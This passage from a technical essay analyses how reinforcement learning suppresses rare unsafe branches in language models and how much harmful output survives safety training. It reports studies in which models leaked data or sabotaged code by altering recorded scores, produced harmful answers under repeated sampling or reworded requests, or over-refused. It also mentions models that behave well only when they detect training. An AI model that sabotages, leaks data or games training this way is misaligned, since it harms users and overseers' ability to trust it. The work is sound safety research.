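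$$R_{\text{RL}}(x) = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S}(x) \cap \mathcal{M}(x) \mid x)}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S}(x) \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. Suppose the base model tries enumeration 70% of the time, algebra 29% and a symmetry argument 1%, and only symmetry works on this problem. If training supports enumeration and algebra, the success rate falls from 1% to zero. If it supports algebra and symmetry equally, the rate rises to $0.01/0.30$, or 3.3%. If it supports symmetry alone, the rate rises to 100%.

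The coverage theorem applies this formula to a set of test problems. It gives a condition for each direction, for $N$ samples per problem and any share $\alpha$ of the problems, provided that $N > \ln(4/\alpha)$.

- *Loss.* Pass@N falls by more than $\alpha/2$ if training supports no working strategy on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the base model's success rate is at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most a share $\alpha/4$.
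- *Amplification.* Pass@N rises by more than $\alpha/4$ if the base model's success rate is at or below $1/(4N)$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the trained model's is at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most a share $\alpha/4$.

With 1,024 samples per problem and $\alpha = 20\%$, for example, $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ is 0.29%. Coverage falls by more than 10 points if the base model succeeds more than 0.29% of the time on at least 95% of all the problems and training leaves the model with no working strategy on a fifth of them. Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the trained model succeeds more than 0.29% of the time on at least 95% of all the problems and the base model succeeds at most once in 4,096 attempts on a fifth of them.

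The library of strategies stays the same in both cases, so a rise in coverage doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy. The proof describes how support from other problems determines which strategies survive. It assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, that the features of different training problems don't overlap, and that updates are exact. Because it assumes exact updates, it leaves out the missed samples in Zhou's explanation.

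Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. The BoxNet result fits the theorem only loosely, because the theorem's amplification condition would require a trained pass@N of at least 56%.

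Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses with 5% probability is absent from 16 responses 44% of the time.

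### The evidence for expansion

ProRL is the best-known case for the view that reinforcement learning can expand the set of solutions a model can reach. *Scaling Up RL* describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. The developers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. Its average score rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

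Average scores don't measure coverage. Part of the gain on puzzles also came from learning to put answers in the required tags, so Wu and colleagues accepted the base model's answers in more formats. ProRL still led the base model on three puzzle tasks, including BoxNet, at the largest number of samples they tried. Of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

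Wu and colleagues suggest that such tasks need several operations, each of which the base model performs unreliably. If a solution takes ten independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, it succeeds about one time in three. A very rare solution can therefore become common without the model learning any new operation, although no one has tested whether this explains ProRL's gains.

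Other studies find that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, either early on or under particular conditions. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that pass@1024 for a trillion-parameter model rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 samples. Some became solvable during training, including some on a separate test set, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems as training continued, and the gains were not visible in overall pass@256.

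The solutions a trained model can reach also depend on where reinforcement learning starts and which problems it uses. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave the model a little help on problems just beyond its reach, so that some rollouts succeeded and earned reward. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

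Training therefore sometimes expands the set of solutions a model can reach, most likely on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds but some attempts during training still earn a reward. Ordinary training on mathematics more often causes a small net loss of reachable solutions.

### Correct answers and unsafe branches

All of these studies follow correct answers, which earn a reward when training samples them, whereas developers want unsafe branches to receive a penalty. A penalty on a correct solution therefore can't explain why that solution disappears. In the Countdown experiment, no training rollout contained the test puzzles, yet many of their solutions stopped appearing in the model's samples. However, similar entrances may have received penalties on the training puzzles, and some of that effect may have carried over.

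These results show that rare branches can disappear from a model's samples even when training doesn't penalize them directly. None of the studies sampled models for harmful output, so they don't show that this happens to unsafe branches. If training occasionally samples an unsafe branch, it may penalize that branch and lower its probability further than it would fall without a direct penalty. If the reward depends only on the final answer and the unsafe branch is a useful shortcut, training may instead amplify it, as it did with rare solutions to BoxNet.

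It is also unclear whether a model could still complete an unsafe branch that it no longer starts. The Countdown model could finish its abandoned solutions partly because every rewarded solution used the same arithmetic. Similarly, an agent that stops deleting files without permission might still be able to, because it deletes files in its permitted work. The Countdown results can't show whether a model would keep a harmful skill that it never practices in rewarded tasks.

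## Whether a penalty reaches unsafe branches that are never sampled

A branch that never appears in a rollout gets no direct penalty, but its probability can still fall. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, describe three ways in which training can make a bad output less likely:

- *Direct penalty.* Training samples the output, scores it badly and lowers its probability.
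- *Loss of share.* Training makes other outputs more likely, which leaves less probability for this one.
- *Generalisation.* Training penalises similar outputs, and the change carries over through the shared parameters.

Direct penalties target unsafe branches, but they weaken as those branches become rarer. When training raises the probability of sampled branches, unsampled branches lose probability whether they are safe or unsafe. Only generalisation could selectively suppress an unsafe branch that training never sampled, and experiments have given conflicting results on how reliably it does so.

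### How fast a direct penalty works

Suppose a policy chooses between a safe action that earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe action that earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the unsafe action, and let $\tau$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps.

1. The average reward is $1-p$. The unsafe action therefore has an advantage of $-(1-p)$, and the safe action has an advantage of $p$.
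2. The ordinary policy gradient changes each action's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The unsafe score changes at a rate of $-p(1-p)$ and the safe score at $+p(1-p)$.
3. The unsafe score therefore falls relative to the safe one at a rate of $2p(1-p)$.
4. In a two-action softmax, a small fall in the relative score lowers $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, so

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = -2p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -2p^2$$

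Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general form of step 3. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$, the logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ changes at the rate $p_iA_i - p_jA_j$.

Solving the equation shows that $1/p$ grows by about $2\tau$. The table starts from a probability of 0.1.

| Final probability of the unsafe action | $\tau$ needed |
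|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 47 |
| 0.001 | about 500 |
| 0.0001 | about 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 |

With a learning rate of 0.1 on the scores, lowering the probability $p$ of a rare action to 0.001 would take about 5,000 steps, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 5 million. Progress slows because the expected change in $p$ per step is roughly proportional to $p^2$ when $p$ is small. One factor of $p$ comes from sampling, since training rarely draws a rare action. The other comes from the softmax, because the same change in score changes the probability less when the action is rare.

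GRPO speeds this up only by a constant factor once the unsafe action is too rare to appear twice in a group of $G$ rollouts. The factor is the size of a lone failure's advantage, $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for groups of 16. Reducing the action's probability to one in a million would still take a $\tau$ of about 130,000.

The equation also describes an average over all the rollouts the policy might sample. If $p$ is 0.01, the rollouts that contain the unsafe action account for 99% of the expected fall. A run that never samples the action misses that 99%.

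Because of shared parameters, rescaled optimiser steps and clipping, these values of $\tau$ aren't forecasts for a particular run. The predicted shape does match a small test by Zhao and colleagues, who could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, but only slightly after that.

### Unsafe episodes that need several unlikely choices

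An agent may have to make several unusual choices before it does harm. Suppose it deletes protected files only if it looks for administrator credentials, then uses them, then skips the confirmation step. If it makes each choice independently 5% of the time, the unsafe episode has a probability of $0.05^3$, or 12.5 in 100,000 episodes. At 1% each, the figure is 0.1 in 100,000. Making each choice five times rarer therefore makes the whole episode 125 times rarer.

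Training can cause such a fall without ever sampling a complete unsafe episode. The search for credentials, at 5%, appears in one episode out of 20. If those episodes score worse because the search wastes time, penalizing them lowers the probability of the whole unsafe sequence. If the search usually helps the agent finish its task, training makes this first step towards the unsafe act more common.

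The agent can also be close to the harmful act even when the total probability is low. If an unusual prompt leads it through the first two choices, and it makes the third 1% of the time, it would delete protected files in 1,000 of 100,000 episodes instead of 0.1. Similarly, in Zhou and Li's arithmetic puzzles, the trained model could often finish solutions that it no longer started.

### A penalty that nobody designed

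A reward can penalise an unsafe action without measuring safety. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on coding problems under a system prompt that told it to leak sensitive data. The reward checked only whether the code solved the problem. Over 60 steps, the share of risky rollouts, those whose code tried to access the network, fell quickly and then settled at a low level above zero.

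The fall came from the model's limited ability. It tended to write code that leaked the data and did nothing else, so the code failed the tests and earned little reward. A more capable model could put the leak inside a working solution and earn full reward, so this indirect penalty might disappear as models improve.

The two-action equation predicts the levelling-off, but this isn't strong evidence for the equation. Any of three default settings in *The Missing Half* could also flatten the curve: a learning rate that declines over the run, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a tight clipping bound of 0.1.

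In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues added a second reward for following instructions, and the share of risky rollouts rose during training. They present this as a danger of combining rewards, but the second reward directly rewarded the leak. Under its grading instructions, the judge looked for the actions mentioned in the system prompt, such as reading a secret file or contacting a web address. Code that attempted both those actions and the coding problem scored 10. Code that attempted the actions but failed to solve the problem scored 7, while a correct solution without them scored 4. The run shows that training strengthens an unsafe branch when the reward favours it, but not that an ordinary instruction-following reward would do so.

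In both runs, the branch was also common enough to sample from the start, because the system prompt included instructions to produce it. The runs therefore show how rewards affect unsafe behaviour that is sampled, but not what happens to behaviour that training never samples.

### Loss of share

Training can change the policy many times without sampling a rare unsafe branch. *F-GRPO* (2026) derives the probability that a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures, and so changes the policy, but misses a particular rare branch. For an unsafe branch with a probability of 1 in 1,000, on a problem the policy solves half the time, adapting the formula gives 98.4% for groups of 16.

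Suppose a policy chooses its main branch with probability 0.90, a safe alternative with probability 0.09 and an unsafe branch with probability 0.01. If training raises only the main branch's score until its probability is 0.999, the other two probabilities fall to 0.0009 and 0.0001. The unsafe branch is now 100 times rarer, but the safe alternative is still nine times as likely as the unsafe branch.

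Sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This brings the unsafe branch back to 0.96%, almost its original 1%. If the model still writes coherently at that temperature, then by the definition used here, loss of share suppressed the branch without removing it.

But the branch's return at a higher temperature doesn't show how it became rare. If a direct penalty had lowered only the unsafe branch's probability to 0.0001, a temperature of 2 would also have restored most of it. Entropy collapse and a direct penalty lead to different results when the main branch becomes unavailable.

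| | Unsafe branch after loss of share | Unsafe branch after a direct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.96% | 0.79% |
| Main branch unavailable | 10% | 0.11% |

An agent might face the last situation when its usual tool returns an error. It would then choose the unsafe branch one time in ten if that branch had only lost share, but about one time in 900 if it had been penalized directly. Developers could therefore learn more by blocking an agent's usual approach than by sampling the same task again, although this is predicted from the softmax and has not been measured.

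The ratio of the safe alternative to the unsafe branch stays at nine to one only if training changes just the main branch's score. Under the exact policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for the main branch and 0 for the other two, the safe alternative declines faster because training samples and penalises it nine times as often. By the time the main branch's probability reaches 0.999, the ratio has fallen to roughly two to one. A reward that treats the two alternatives alike can therefore increase the unsafe branch's share of the remaining probability.

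An unsampled branch can also gain probability. *BroRL* (2025) splits the effect of an update into contributions from sampled correct tokens, sampled incorrect tokens and unsampled tokens, and *F-GRPO* notes that the contribution from unsampled tokens can raise or lower the total probability of correct answers. Suppose none of 16 rollouts samples the unsafe branch, and the learning rate is 0.1. If 15 rollouts take the main branch and succeed while one takes the safe alternative and fails, the unsafe branch loses about 2% of its probability. If the 15 fail and the one succeeds, the unsafe branch gains about 2%.

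In practice, rare tokens tend to become less likely relative to the most likely token. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked the average log-probabilities of the most likely token and of lower-ranked ones during GRPO. The gap between them widened, and the policy sampled its top choice more and more often. Training only on rewarded responses strengthened this trend, while training only on penalised responses slowed it but didn't stop it.

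Rare branches also lose share more slowly as the policy approaches certainty. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that rewarding a token with probability $1-\varepsilon$ changes that probability by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. A reward of the same size therefore changes the main branch's probability about 10,000 times less at 99.9% than at 90%, so in a nearly deterministic policy it barely reduces the probability of the remaining rare branches.

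### What a penalty for drift preserves

To penalise drift from the starting model, the usual training objective subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

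$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The exponential is always positive, so every branch with a nonzero probability in the starting model also has a nonzero probability in the optimum. Branches with equal rewards also keep their original probability ratio. If the reward doesn't penalize an unsafe shortcut that works as well as a safe method, the optimum keeps the two in the same proportion as before training.

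A nonzero probability can still be extremely small. If an unsafe branch starts at 1% probability and earns a reward of 0 while every other branch earns 1, its probability at the optimum depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Optimal probability of the unsafe branch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% |
| 0.3 | 0.036% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 48 billion |

The formula describes the end of ideal training, which a real run may never reach. Even without a KL penalty to slow the decline, the two-action equation requires a $\tau$ of more than a million to lower the branch's probability to 1 in 2.2 million. When $\beta$ is small, the unsafe branch will probably stay well above its optimal probability, because direct penalties weaken long before the branch reaches it.

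*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the way GRPO usually estimates the KL penalty produces a biased gradient, so training doesn't optimise the stated objective. The estimate also comes from the policy's own rollouts, so if a rare branch falls below its intended probability, the penalty can directly raise that probability only when training samples the branch.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ can push a model towards a few correct outputs if the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. This prediction is qualitative, but it means the formula may overstate how much variety survives. For agents, the formula holds for whole episodes only if the environment is deterministic. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a random environment, weighting episodes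 this way would also mean changing the environment's behaviour, which the agent can't do.

### The squeezing effect

Penalising one rare output can also lower the probability of other outputs that were never sampled in training. This happens because the penalty raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token's score rises the most.

In the earlier example, the main branch, the safe alternative and the unsafe branch have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One deliberately large penalty on the unsafe branch, with the learning rate times the advantage equal to −1, changes their scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The main branch rises to 95.6%, the safe alternative falls to 4.3%, and the unsafe branch falls to 0.16%. The safe alternative loses more than half of its probability, even though its score rises, because the main branch's score rises much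 more. Any other very rare branch, safe or unsafe, would lose about 57% of its probability.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes how penalising one output changes the probabilities of the others, which it calls the *squeezing effect*. In a simplified model with one output layer, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains. The other outputs tend to lose probability too, especially when the distribution is already concentrated and the penalised output is rare. Penalising a rare token also lowers entropy, so squeezing can contribute to entropy collapse.

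Squeezing can therefore make an unsampled unsafe branch rarer, but not because the branch is unsafe. Two very rare branches lose almost the same fraction of their probability, so the ratio between them barely changes. A penalty on one harmful output can reduce harmless alternatives as much as it reduces a different harmful output.

Ren found signs of squeezing in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of existing responses, one preferred and one rejected. With prolonged training, the preferred responses, the rejected responses and random sequences absent from the training data all became less likely. The model also became more confident in whichever token it already ranked first at each point.

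DPO can repeatedly penalise a rejected response, however unlikely the model is to write it. In reinforcement learning, the penalised outputs come from the policy itself, so they tend to be more likely, and Ren expects less squeezing. The advantages in a GRPO group also sum to zero, so where all the rollouts share the same preceding text, their effects on the score of a token that none of them sampled cancel, apart from any weighting by length. Once the responses diverge, each update acts in a different context and the effects no longer cancel.

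Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing nevertheless occurs in GRPO and drives entropy collapse. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the average log-probability of greedy responses rose from −124.3 before training to −122.4 afterwards, which makes the typical greedy response about 6.5 times as likely. Squeezing could explain this rise, but so could rewards for successful responses. Their proof is also faulty because it lowers one token's score and leaves the others unchanged, which would raise the probability of every other token. It would have to include the upward push on the common tokens that Ren describes.

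Developers can reduce squeezing, but the remedies create safety problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to large gradients from rejected answers that already have a low probability under the model. Damping those gradients would also weaken penalties on rare unsafe answers. Ren instead trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and Claude did so 60% of the time. But if the rejected responses are dangerous, the imitation training teaches the model to produce them, and Ren warns that the later penalties may not fully undo this.

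### Whether penalties generalise to unsampled behaviour

Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, whether a penalty on one output generalises to another depends on the parameter changes that would make each more likely. The penalty also lowers the second output's probability if those changes are similar, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

Two outputs can be similar in this sense even if one is safe and the other isn't. An agent that deletes temporary files with permission uses many of the same commands as one that deletes protected files without permission. If training rewards the permitted deletions and never samples the unauthorised ones, generalisation may make the unauthorised deletions more likely. A penalty on unauthorised edits might counteract this, but only if the network represents lack of permission as a feature that those edits and the unauthorised deletions share.

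Some evidence suggests that penalties spread beyond the outputs sampled in training. Zhao and colleagues found that concentrating penalties on bad outputs during training also reduced bad outputs on held-out prompts, although these came from the same sources as the training prompts. Safety training can also spread too far, so that a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar formula to study this over-refusal.

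A harder test is whether safety training on one kind of behaviour affects a very different kind. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful questions with refusals and 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers. They then trained the models on coding problems under system prompts whose instructions, hints or background information might lead to sabotage, such as changing recorded accuracy scores or exhausting a computer's memory. The refusal examples did not need to involve such code.

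Refusal training substantially reduced sabotage in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, even though sabotage is far removed from the harms in the safety data, but it barely affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on harmful answers made the two Qwen models slightly riskier and, unexpectedly, made the Llama model safer. Refusal training had the models imitate examples instead of penalising outputs they sampled, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

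A small change in where information appears can sharply alter a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, background information that might motivate sabotage. When the information was in the system prompt, 5.8% of training runs contained at least one risky rollout, averaged over types of sabotage. When the model worked as an agent and found the same information in a file, the figure was 69.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 3.3% and 84.2%.

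The information was harder to ignore in the agent setting, because the file's name marked it as an important message and the model was instructed to consider everything it found. That may explain much of the increase. But a developer who had trained and tested only with system prompts would have seen few risky rollouts to penalise and had little reason to expect sabotage in most of the agent runs.

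## How much harmful output remains in safety-trained models

Direct penalties weaken as an unsafe branch gets rarer, so some unsafe branches should survive safety training at low probabilities. Researchers have looked for these branches by giving finished models the same harmful request hundreds or thousands of times, and have found harmful answers to many requests that the models normally refuse. The count depends heavily on who or what judges the answers.

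### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of safeguards. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each model generated one answer to each request by greedy decoding and another 10,000 at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million sampled answers. A small language model trained to judge such answers scored each one from 0 to 1 by how much it would help someone carry out the request. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

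| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1 to 56. The percentages are shares of requests, and a request is included even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. When asked how to make a fake passport, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one sample and scored 0. In another, it warned that this was illegal, then listed general steps "for educational purposes" and scored 0.75.

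A short test can also rank models in the wrong order. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

These results show that unsafe branches remain after safety training, but not how entropy collapse affects them. Angell and colleagues tested only finished models, not the same model before and after a collapse. They describe all five as safety-fine-tuned, which can mean imitating good answers, training on preferred and rejected pairs, or reinforcement learning, and they did not group the models by training method. Zhou and Li describe a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model whose training ended with RLVR. But this doesn't establish that RLVR caused OLMo's low total, because the five models also differ in size, data and developer.

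The models also answered single questions without long reasoning or tools. The rates may be quite different for agents or for the strongest current models.

### Estimating a rare probability from fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute and still gives only a rough estimate. If 10 of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

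Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from $k$ answers written by the copy is

$$\hat P_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio $p/q$ gives less weight to answers that the copy writes more often than the original. The estimate is right on average because $q$ cancels:

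$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the copy gives it 1 time in 10. A set of 1,000 samples from the original would miss it about 90% of the time. The same number from the copy would contain it about 100 times, each with a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$, so the estimate would be $100 \times 0.001/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. That estimate would typically be off by about 10%. Sampling from the original would take more than a million answers to be as precise.

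The method can fail if the copy is harmful in different ways from the original. Suppose the original writes a second harmful answer once in 20,000 samples, but the copy writes it only once in a million. A run of 1,000 samples from the copy will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will leave out a third of the true risk. If the run does include it, that one sample has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate by 5 percentage points, to more than 300 times the true value.

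The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found nothing harmful, so the lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, have no independent check.

Estimates that need less computation made it possible to test how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

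The worst of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the researchers also sampled the models directly, drawing 100 answers to each request in a subset of 100.

| Model | Harmful answer to original wording | Harmful answer to worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

By the definitions used here, training had suppressed many of these harmful branches without removing them. A developer who tested only the original wording would have missed most of them, even with 100 samples per request.

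### When the prompt is random

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate the probability that a prompt drawn from a known distribution makes a model produce a particular rare output. They call this task *low probability estimation*. Their models always choose the top-scoring token, so only the prompt is random.

They give two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and inputs that were rare in training may become common in deployment, especially if someone chooses them deliberately. A particularly hard case would be a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is.

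The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which here searches for prompts that produce the target token, gave the best estimates.

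They also tried extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and estimates how far its tail extends. It was less accurate, but it doesn't need to find any prompt that triggers the behaviour, so it could help with a branch that no search can reach. For example, if a model computes a secure hash (a scrambled code for its input), finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

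*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the problem into a series of rising score levels and multiplies the chances of passing each one. Eight levels with a 1-in-10 chance each would give a probability of 1 in 100 million. Both papers estimate the probability of single tokens, which is much simpler than recognising a harmful answer or series of actions.

### How much could be judge error

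A judge that makes rare mistakes can make a safe model look unsafe. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never writes anything harmful will still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how far this explanation can go. Suppose all of that model's harmful answers were judge errors, and that the error rate $f$ was the same for every request. Then

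$$1 - (1-f)^{10{,}000} = 0.179, \qquad f \approx 0.00002$$

or about 1 in 51,000. The same error rate would flag 17.9% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, far below the observed 74.0%. To make up the difference, about 68% of requests would need at least one answer that was really harmful.

The smaller test, with 100 samples per request, supports the same conclusion. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would flag about 1 request in 100 by mistake, but it flagged 11 for Llama-3.1-8B with the original wording.

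This reasoning assumes a constant error rate, which is unlikely. The judge flagged none of about 2.6 million Olmo answers to the other 257 requests, so it seems reliable on plain refusals. Mistakes are more likely on partial, confused or fictional answers, which are more common for some models and requests than for others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same StrongREJECT judge on harder material. People checked 6,642 answers the judge had flagged as harmful, most of them from models under attack. The paper reports that 1,437 of these answers, or 78%, were harmful, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Either 22% or 78% of the flagged answers were therefore harmless, depending on which number is right.

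On the worse reading, a single flagged answer is probably a false alarm, but ten flagged answers to one request would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because a judge can misclassify the same kind of answer every time. The paper still recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a failure. It also found that a panel of judges could agree almost unanimously and be wrong, so adding more judges doesn't reliably fix the problem.

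*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for false alarms and found that repeated sampling remained highly effective. Most successful runs produced several harmful answers, so their success didn't depend on one doubtful judgement.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judgements with a person's. They gave Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, unchanged, and sampled 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. None of their three automatic methods had counted any successes with one answer per request.

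| How success was decided | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A Qwen3 model using StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| One author's informal reading | about 42% |

The first method counts incoherent text as a success if it contains no refusal. The classifier graded only one answer per request, chosen by a separate scoring program. The author read the answers using subjective criteria, but largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on those it had counted as successes. If the author's reading is roughly right, repeated sampling produced harmful answers to about 21 of the 50 requests, and the classifier's count was nearly twice that.

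Nguyen, Menon and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers improbable but not impossible. More samples also produce more incoherent text, some of which can fool a judge.

Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluation methods to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. One researcher, following written guidelines, labelled 48 of the answers harmful. Results from the four methods below differed widely from those labels.

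| Method | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Many of the answers OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged were clear errors, because they were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the harmful answers it missed came from requests for it. An absurd fake news story could count as compliance under one standard and harmless parody under another. The researcher's own standard varied with the subject. Steps for hacking counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm.

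Judges can therefore undercount harmful answers as well as overcount them. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is imprecise, but a low, constant error rate can't explain it, and people who read Llama 2's answers also found harmful ones. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B is less certain because a much lower error rate could produce it.

### Temperature and random seeds

A model can refuse a request in one sample and comply in another, even without thousands of attempts. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in sampling). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

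Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. On average, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at 1.0. Greedy decoding, used at a temperature of zero, should give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences in parallel computation can change which token has the highest probability.

The judge also caused some of the changes. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers with all five seeds on 154 requests, but the judge labelled the answers inconsistently on 9 of those requests. For Llama 3.1, this happened on only 1 of 643 requests.

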